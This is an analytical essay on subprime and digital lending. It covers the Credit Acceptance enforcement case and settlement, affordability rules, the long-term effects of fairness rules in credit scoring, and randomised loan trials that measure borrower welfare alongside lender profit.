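In their complaint, the CFPB and New York also accused the company of hiding the cost of credit. Ms. B's dealer accepted $5,614 plus her trade-in, a total of $7,864, for a purchase priced at $10,542 before interest. The plaintiffs argued that the other $2,678 was really a finance charge. They calculated that New York borrowers paid an average of more than 38% a year when such charges were included, although their contracts listed rates of about 23% or 24% and state law capped rates at 25%.

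They argued that the payment formula pushed dealers to raise prices for customers with low scores. Suppose the company pays 70% of expected collections and a dealer wants $6,600 for a car. Expected collections must then be about $9,430. A customer with a score of 56% would have to owe about $16,800 in total, and one with a score of 50% about $18,900. The customer less likely to repay would owe about $2,000 more for the same car, and the extra debt would make default even more likely.

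Dealers also had financial incentives to add products such as service contracts, which pay for certain repairs. The complaint alleged that the company ignored signs that dealers were misleading customers into thinking these products were required. According to the CFPB, the company's revenue from such products was about $250 million in 2020.

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Files Amicus Brief Supporting CFPB Enforcement Action against Credit Acceptance Corporation* (2023) calls the company's model "designed to fail". That seems too strong, because the company earns more when loans succeed. The evidence better fits a company that was willing to fund loans that were likely to fail, at the right price.

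### The company's defence

Credit Acceptance (2023) asked the court to dismiss the case. On affordability, it mainly argued that no statute or regulation required a car finance company to consider whether a customer could repay, or to ask about their debts and expenses. Congress had imposed such duties on mortgage lenders and credit card issuers, and the company said a court shouldn't extend them to car loans.

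The company also said it used the score only to decide what to pay the dealer, not to approve customers or set the terms of their contracts. It required proof of income and refused contracts whose payments exceeded a set share of that income. Dealers and customers agreed on prices before the company had any contact with the customers. Federal law gave the CFPB no authority over dealers.

The score can influence a customer's terms, though it doesn't set them directly. According to the company's annual report, dealers can interact with the scoring system to "optimize the structure of each transaction" before they hand over the car. A dealer who can see how the payment varies with the price and the deposit has a reason to adjust both.

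The company had a stronger answer to the claim about hidden charges, arguing that the fair comparison was with what dealers actually charged cash customers, which the complaint didn't show. The $5,614 that Ms. B's dealer received was the price of a risky debt, and the dealer might never have sold her the car for $7,864 in cash.

The income check was a weak test of affordability. *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes an alleged loan to a mother of two who earned $950 a month. The payments were $260 a month, about 27% of her income, which left her $690 for everything else. The company collected $8,400, and her car was repossessed twice. Her payments match Ms. B's, so she may be the same person. If so, the company collected about 5% more than it had forecast and about $2,800 more than it paid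 the dealer, before costs. The forecast would then have been accurate, but it didn't measure whether she could afford the car.

### The CFPB withdraws and the states settle

The court paused the case in August 2023 while the Supreme Court considered a separate challenge to the CFPB's funding, and resumed it in July 2024. On 24 April 2025 the CFPB asked to withdraw, and the court agreed five days later, according to the CFPB's *Credit Acceptance Corporation*. The CFPB called its decision "consistent with principles of justice and fairness", and Reuters notes that the agency has curtailed much of its enforcement during President Trump's second term. The withdrawal left the allegations undecided, and New York continued the case.

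Other states had been investigating the company separately, and the settlement of 17 September 2026 resolved both matters. The published totals differ because they count different things:

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Debt relief for people whose cars the company had repossessed | 388 |
| Debt relief for people who still had their cars | 246 |
| Cash for borrowers | 60 |
| **Total for consumers** | **694** |
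| Payment to the states | 15.5 |
| **Overall total** | **709.5** |

The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Settlement with Credit Acceptance Corporation* (2026) uses the first total and rounds the states' share to $15 million. Law360's *Auto Lender OKs $709.5M Multistate Deal Over Subprime Loans* uses the second, which Reuters rounds to $710 million. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Credit Acceptance Corporation to pay $75 million, forgive $630 million* (2026) separates the debt relief from the cash, which comes to $75.5 million.

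The cash is a little over a quarter of the company's net income for the first half of 2026. The debt relief is valuable to the more than 55,000 people who will get it, particularly those who can now keep their cars. It probably costs the company much less than its face value of $634 million, because a lender that expects to collect only part of a debt loses only that part by forgiving it.

### What has to change

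The settlement also requires changes to how the company lends:

- If a borrower with one of certain risky loans defaults within 12 or 18 months, the company must forgive 95% of the debt. It can't sue for the rest or sell it to a debt collector. This covers loans made since December 2025 and lasts for five years from 2 November 2026.
- The company must warn customers before they sign if similar loans have often defaulted, and tell them what the car is worth.
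- For seven years, the price of a car can't exceed 109% of its retail book value for certain customers.
- The company must have procedures to stop dealers charging more than the advertised price or raising prices because of a customer's credit.
- Customers must get clearer information about add-on products and an easier way to cancel them, and the company must monitor dealers' sales of them.

Connecticut's announcement and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement with Subprime Auto Lender* (2026) both say that the attorneys general objected to loans that the company expected to bring in less than the principal. Neither mentions a ban on such loans or a minimum score, and both describe the loans that qualify for relief only as "certain risky" ones.

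The 95% rule should still affect the forecasts, because it reduces what the company can collect when a loan fails quickly. In the example, a borrower who stops after 8 payments still owes about $6,200 after the car is sold. The company could previously try to collect all of that, but if the loan qualifies, it can now ask for only about $310. A model that accounts for this would give such loans lower scores, so the company would pay dealers less for them or stop funding them.

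However, the company already lost money on these loans. The borrower who stops after 22 payments is outside the 18-month limit, and the company would still make $2,660. If real loans follow this pattern, the rule will discourage quick failures more than slow, profitable ones. The price cap may help more with the slow failures, since it reduces how much people owe.

### The lender's risk and the borrower's ability to repay

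The company's legal argument relies on the difference between the lender's risk, which the score measures, and affordability for the borrower, which an ability-to-repay rule would require the company to check. A high risk of default usually makes a loan bad for both sides, but Credit Acceptance can offset its risk by paying the dealer less, which does not compensate the borrower.

US federal law requires mortgage lenders to determine in good faith, from documented information, that the borrower has a reasonable ability to repay. Credit card issuers must consider whether a customer can make the minimum payments. In 2017 the CFPB adopted a similar rule for payday loans and for loans secured on a car the borrower already owns, but revoked it in 2020 before lenders had to comply. No equivalent federal rule covers loans to buy a car, so authorities have to rely on general bans on unfair, deceptive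 or abusive conduct, as the CFPB and New York did against Credit Acceptance.

Under the FCA's affordability rules, most consumer lenders in Britain must consider whether the customer can make each payment on time without borrowing more, missing other bills they have to pay, or significantly harming their finances. The money should come from the customer's income, or from savings or assets they clearly intend to use. Money from a forced sale of the car therefore wouldn't make a loan affordable, even though it counts towards Credit Acceptance's score.

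The European Union's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, comes closer to an outright ban. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 and requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest. They may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations "in the manner required" by the agreement. In the example, only two borrowers in ten do that, and paying the dealer less wouldn't change that number. If the assessment uses automated processing, the customer can also ask for an explanation and a human review.

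A strict affordability rule would also refuse some people who would have repaid, and Credit Acceptance argues that many of its customers couldn't otherwise buy the cars they need to get to work. If two of the ten borrowers in the example keep their cars and their jobs, refusing all ten would protect eight people but harm two. Lenders also have to estimate affordability from income and typical expenses, so it is another proxy, though it is closer to the borrower's interests than expected collections are.

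The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their developers must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy for the system's intended purpose. A model that correctly predicted eight repossessions in ten could meet that requirement if its purpose was to forecast collections. Lenders will have to assess such a model's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, which might draw attention to the repossessions. But the Act doesn't require them to refuse a loan that the borrower can't afford, so in the EU that protection comes mainly from the consumer credit directive.

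## Microloan trials that measure borrower welfare alongside profit

Researchers have persuaded lenders to approve some applicants at random to test whether loans leave borrowers better off, mostly in low- and middle-income countries where the loans are small. A lender could in principle use the results to include borrower welfare in its objective and see how much profit that costs.

### When a profitable loan also helps the borrower

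Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model how a loan changes the borrower's own credit score. In their simulations, repaying raises the score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the probability of repayment, then

expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive when p is above two-thirds. The lender's approval threshold depends on its own gain and loss instead. Liu and colleagues simulate lenders that lose 4 or 10 times as much on a default as they gain on a repayment. The other rows of the table apply the same formulas to less cautious lenders.

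| Lender's loss on a default, as a multiple of its gain on a repayment | Approval threshold | Expected change in score for a borrower at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | +55 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | −15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −38 |

A lender that approves only people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying is choosing borrowers whose scores should rise on average, so maximising profit at that threshold can't lower a group's average score. Liu and colleagues treat this as the normal case, because a bank loses the sum it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when one repays.

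That reasoning is weaker when interest rates are high or the lender puts little of its own money at risk. A multiple of 1.5 matches the earlier example of a £1,000 loan at a high interest rate. In the hypothetical Credit Acceptance loans, where two borrowers in ten pay in full, the lender would gain an average of $2,800 per loan, while the average borrower's score would fall by 105 points.

Strict lenders also turn away people who would benefit from a loan. Someone with a 75% chance of repaying would gain about 19 points on average, but a lender that requires an 80% chance rejects them.

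### What fairness rules do in the model

Liu and colleagues use the model to test two common fairness rules. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay, which was the aim of Meursault and colleagues' lower threshold for poorer areas.

Both rules usually lead to more lending to the disadvantaged group, which helps up to a point. In an invented example, ten applicants from such a group have repayment chances of 95%, 90%, 85%, and then in steps of ten points down to 15%. The lender loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment, and applicants it refuses keep their old scores.

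| People approved out of ten | Average change in score | Lender's profit (in repaid loans) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (most profitable) | +15.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 (best for the group) | +17.6 | 1.25 |
| 6 | +14.6 | −0.75 |
| 9 | −6.8 | −7.5 |

If the lender approves nine in ten people from a much larger, better-off group, demographic parity pushes it towards the last row, because it loses less money by lending to the small group at a loss than by turning away good customers from the large one.

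Liu and colleagues found a similar result when they applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When the lender lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity left them about as well off as ordinary profit maximisation did. When the loss was ten times the gain, the lender was already so cautious that neither rule led to harmful lending.

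Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the lender was already approving a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's. Both rules do better when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because it is then making too few loans to begin with.

Liu and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of maximising the group's average score while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. In the example, a lender willing to give up 0.25 units of profit would approve four people.

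*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea with an algorithm that keeps the chance of producing a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), methods of this kind estimate later effects by reweighting past outcomes, much as YouTube's system reweights old recommendations. Reweighting doesn't help with applicants whom lenders have always refused.

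A more basic limitation of the model is that a credit score is a lender's measure. A borrower who defaults loses 150 points, even if the loan helped them avoid eviction.

### Predicting repayment and predicting benefit

The treatment effect of a loan is the difference between how the borrower fares with it and how they would have fared without it. A person can be very likely to repay a loan and still not benefit from it. The following applicants are invented, and their well-being is rated from 0 to 10.

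| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Well-being with the loan | Well-being without it | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk buying a newer phone | 95% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Driver paying off another lender | 85% | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Trader paying a clinic bill | 70% | 5 | 3 | +2 |

A lender with an 80% threshold approves the clerk and the driver but refuses the trader, the only one of the three a loan would help.

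Surveying its customers wouldn't show the lender this either, because it chose people who were doing better anyway. The two people it approved would report an average well-being of 5.5 and the trader would report 3, so the loans would seem to raise well-being by 2.5 points, when they actually lowered it by an average of half a point among borrowers.

If a lottery decides who gets a loan, the people with and without loans are alike on average, and any later difference between large groups is probably due to the loans. Researchers can't observe the effect on a particular person, because nobody both gets the loan and goes without it, so a model can only estimate average effects for people with similar characteristics.

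A cheaper method is to compare people just above a lender's threshold with people just below it. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2022), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, did this in Malawi and found that access to phone loans did no detectable harm to people's financial well-being, although most borrowers repaid late and paid high late fees. The method covers only applicants near the threshold, so it gives little evidence about the effects of moving the threshold a long way.

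### A trial of phone loans in Nigeria

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with a Nigerian company that lends through a phone app and scores applicants using data from their phones. Loans usually last 28 days and cost 15% to 22% a month. The average first loan in the study was about $15. The company charges no late fee, but anyone who defaults can't borrow from it again.

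The trial included 46,937 new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020. The company approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless the application looked fraudulent, and applied its usual score threshold to the other half. It also randomly varied the maximum first loan it offered, from about $3 to $36. The researchers surveyed applicants by phone about three months later and included 1,618 of them in their analysis.

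Automatic approval mainly affected people whose scores were below the threshold. They borrowed about $30 more from the company than similar people under the usual rule, and less from friends and family. Their subjective well-being was 0.281 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.49). The well-being index combines life satisfaction with a standard nine-question measure of depression, and most of the improvement came from less depression. People above the threshold, who would have got a loan anyway, showed no effect.

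Larger loan offers had no significant effect on well-being. Automatic approval did not significantly change income, spending, ability to cope with shocks, or women's economic empowerment, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large changes. The journal version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusions.

The gain in well-being is surprisingly large for the amount borrowed. Björkegren and colleagues cite a review in which cash grants averaging $956 improved mental health by 0.105 standard deviations. Adjusted for prices in the same way, the extra borrowing in Nigeria came to $86, which borrowers had to repay. The researchers suggest that small sums help a lot when they arrive just as someone needs them, which is plausible, since people borrowed for expenses such as rent and medical bills. But the confidence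 interval for the gain also includes effects no bigger than those of the grants.

The trial has other limitations. The analysis covered only 3.4% of the people in the trial. The researchers also left out people the company had never scored, who made up 31% of those surveyed in the automatic-approval group and 13% in the other group. After reweighting the data, they found the remaining groups similar on characteristics such as age and education, but the groups could still differ in unmeasured ways. At the time of the survey, borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the credit they had received, so many of them had benefited from the money before bearing the full cost of repaying it.

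Of the borrowers, 94% said they didn't regret borrowing from the company. On average, they estimated a 62% chance that they would borrow again within 30 days, but only 42% did. This overestimate is a good sign, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive user, the people most at risk are those who expect to stop and then don't.

Trials elsewhere have found mixed but mostly modest results. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and reviews such trials, concludes that traditional microcredit did not transform borrowers' incomes or cause widespread harm. None of the trials in its seven-country comparison found a significant change in household income. Expensive loans can still help. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* found significant net benefits from randomly approved loans at an annual rate of 200%.

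### A credit score that includes well-being

Once a trial has measured who benefits, a lender can try to predict it. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) does this with the Nigerian data, using a rule from Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*. The lender approves an applicant when

(1 − a) × predicted profit + a × predicted welfare ≥ 0

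where predicted welfare means the loan's treatment effect on the borrower, and a is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much welfare counts. At a = 0 the lender cares only about profit.

Three invented applicants show what changes as a rises. The figures for profit and welfare are in standardised units.

| Applicant | Profit | Welfare | Combined score at a = 0.1 | At a = 0.5 | At a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
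| Ngozi | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Tunde | −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 1.40 | 2.68 |
| Musa | −2.0 | 1.0 | −1.70 | −0.50 | 0.70 |

When a = 0, the lender approves only Ngozi, making a profit of 1 while welfare falls by 0.5. When a = 0.1, it also approves Tunde, which reduces profit by 0.2 and raises total welfare to 2.5. When a = 0.9, it approves Tunde and Musa but refuses Ngozi, which raises total welfare to 4 but leaves the lender with a loss of 2.2.

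The rule maximises the weighted total because each person adds their own amount to it, and the rule includes everyone whose amount isn't negative. If the predictions are right, no other policy can produce more profit and more welfare at once. The first steps away from pure profit also give up the least profit for the welfare gained, because the lender starts with people like Tunde, who cost little and gain a lot. Rolf and colleagues call the set of best available combinations of profit and welfare the Pareto frontier.

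They also show that many fairness rules are equivalent to versions of the welfare rule. Lowering the threshold for a group has the same effect as adding Lieli and White's premium equally to every loan in that group, whereas the welfare rule can vary the premium from person to person.

Rolf and colleagues also applied this method to about 40,000 videos that YouTube had recommended, using popularity in place of profit and a rating of each video's "social health" in place of welfare. They estimated that average social health could rise substantially with almost no loss of popularity.

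*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* estimates that the Nigerian lender would raise average customer welfare by 11% if it gave up 0.1% of profit, and by about 61% if it gave up 1%. Raising a from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut profit by 27% and increase welfare by almost 300%.

### How far to trust the 11%

The paper gives these gains only as percentages, which don't show how much better off anyone would be. Average welfare at the profit-maximising end of the frontier was negative. If it was, for example, −0.010 standard deviations, an 11% improvement would take it to −0.0089 and a 61% improvement to −0.0039, so the average loan would still do slight harm. An 11% gain on a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations would be 20 times as large as an 11% improvement on −0.010.

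The negative starting point is doubtful. A profit-maximising lender approves mainly people with high credit scores, but the company approved people above the threshold in both halves of the trial, so there were hardly any high scorers without loans to compare them with. The trial is decent evidence that people just outside the company's usual standards benefited, but weak evidence that its regular customers didn't. A lender would need much better evidence before refusing regular customers loans for their own good.

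The welfare predictions are also crude because they use only the applicant's credit score. Two applicants with the same score get the same prediction, even if one needs a clinic and the other wants a phone. In these data, loans to people with high scores were the most profitable, while people with low scores benefited most. For small values of a, the new rule therefore does much the same as lowering the approval threshold.

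Noise makes the estimates too optimistic as well, because some of the highest predicted benefits are high only by luck (the regressional form of Goodhart's law). Rolf and colleagues prove that the loss such errors cause in the weighted total can't exceed

(1 − a) × average error in predicted profit + a × average error in predicted welfare

This is more reassuring for the lender than for borrowers. When a is 0.1, welfare predictions can be badly wrong without affecting the weighted total much, but borrowers who got unsuitable loans still have to repay them.

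The paper states that it covers one setting over three months and that its simple models make errors. Its profit measure also leaves out the fixed cost of making a loan, which could matter a good deal for a $15 loan. No fuller version seems to have followed, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* describes the scores as still in development.

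Better data might make predictions of who benefits from a loan more useful. In *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2023) studied a trial in Egypt in which a lender offered some business owners loans four times as large as their previous ones and others loans twice as large. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, average business profits were 10% higher with the larger loans after two and a half years, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also used a model with psychological test results to predict how much each owner would benefit. The owners with the highest predicted benefits gained substantially, while those with the lowest lost money. An average effect near zero can therefore hide large gains and losses, and a lender that could tell these owners apart would do a lot of good by lending to those who would gain.

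### Profit and access in three countries

A lender with better models may simply use them to make more money. *Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effects of doing so, using trials in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia that randomly approved applicants. The applicants were near the lenders' approval thresholds, according to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Profits and social impacts*. Athey and colleagues trained models to predict the profit on each loan, then calculated what each lender would have earned by lending only to the most profitable third.

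They compared this with a balanced policy that lends to the most profitable third within each fifth of the income distribution, which keeps the mix of richer and poorer borrowers about the same.

| | South Africa | Philippines | All three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in profit margin from the most profitable third (percentage points) | 7.4 | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Gain under the balanced policy (percentage points) | 3.6 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
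| Estimated effect of the profit-maximising policy on borrowers' income | +18% | +47% | |
| Standard error of that effect (percentage points) | 31 | 37 | |

In Bosnia the models couldn't reliably predict which applicants would be profitable.

Choosing borrowers purely by profit would have shifted loans away from women, people with less education and people on lower incomes. But at the British high-cost lender, choosing by long-run profit would probably have given loans to more of the immigrants and older people whom staff were turning away. The effect of profit scoring on access therefore depends on which customers are profitable and whom the lender was already refusing.

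Under the balanced policy, lenders give up about half of their gain in South Africa and 36% in the Philippines, but still earn more than before. A regulator or a charitable investor could reasonably ask for something like it. It protects only the income mix, though, so women could still lose out within each income band.

The income estimates are too imprecise to be of much use. In South Africa, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 79%. So the study can't establish whether the most profitable borrowers also benefit most, which is what a lender that wants both profit and borrower welfare would most like to know.

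Altiorem also points out that profit is easier to predict than a loan's effect on the borrower, so lenders will probably get better at predicting profit faster. Every loan automatically produces repayment data, but measuring its effect requires assigning loans by lottery and running a survey. A lottery costs little when the loans are $15, but few mortgage lenders would want to hold one.

### Telling loan officers to look for the poor

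A lender that wants to serve poorer people has to get its staff to do it. Karlan, Osman and Zinman (2018, *Dangers of a Double-Bottom Line*) worked with two for-profit Philippine banks that wanted to make more small loans to the poor without losing money. The banks added ten questions to their application software to estimate how likely a household was to be poor. All 27 loan officers who handled these loans in 20 branches used the same software.

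In half the branches, chosen at random, trainers told the officers what the questions were for, reminded them of the bank's social mission, and assured them that poorer applicants who met the bank's other criteria were no riskier. In the other branches, trainers called the questions "additional household information".

Over the next two years, the officers who had heard about the social mission didn't bring in more poor applicants; the number stayed at about one per officer, out of 45 applications. Their applicants had incomes about 43% higher and assets about 72% higher than applicants in the other branches. The default rate on their loans was also 3.4 percentage points higher, although that estimate is only just significant. All of these figures are imprecise because there were so few officers.

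The most likely reason is the officers' pay. They earned bonuses for making new loans and for keeping repayments on time, but nothing extra for finding poor clients. In terms of the welfare rule, the banks had announced a second goal but left *a* at zero. In a survey two years later, loan officers at the banks said they considered profit the more important part of their job, and they believed poor borrowers were less profitable, despite what management had told them. Karlan and colleagues suspect that the trained officers used the poverty questions to avoid the people the banks wanted to reach. The survey included officers who hadn't taken part in the experiment, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

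Karlan and colleagues suggest that banks include social results in staff evaluations, or keep social programmes separate from ordinary lending. A bonus for each poor client would have given the officers a reason to look for such clients. But the officers also handled the applications, so some might have overstated applicants' poverty to earn the bonus.
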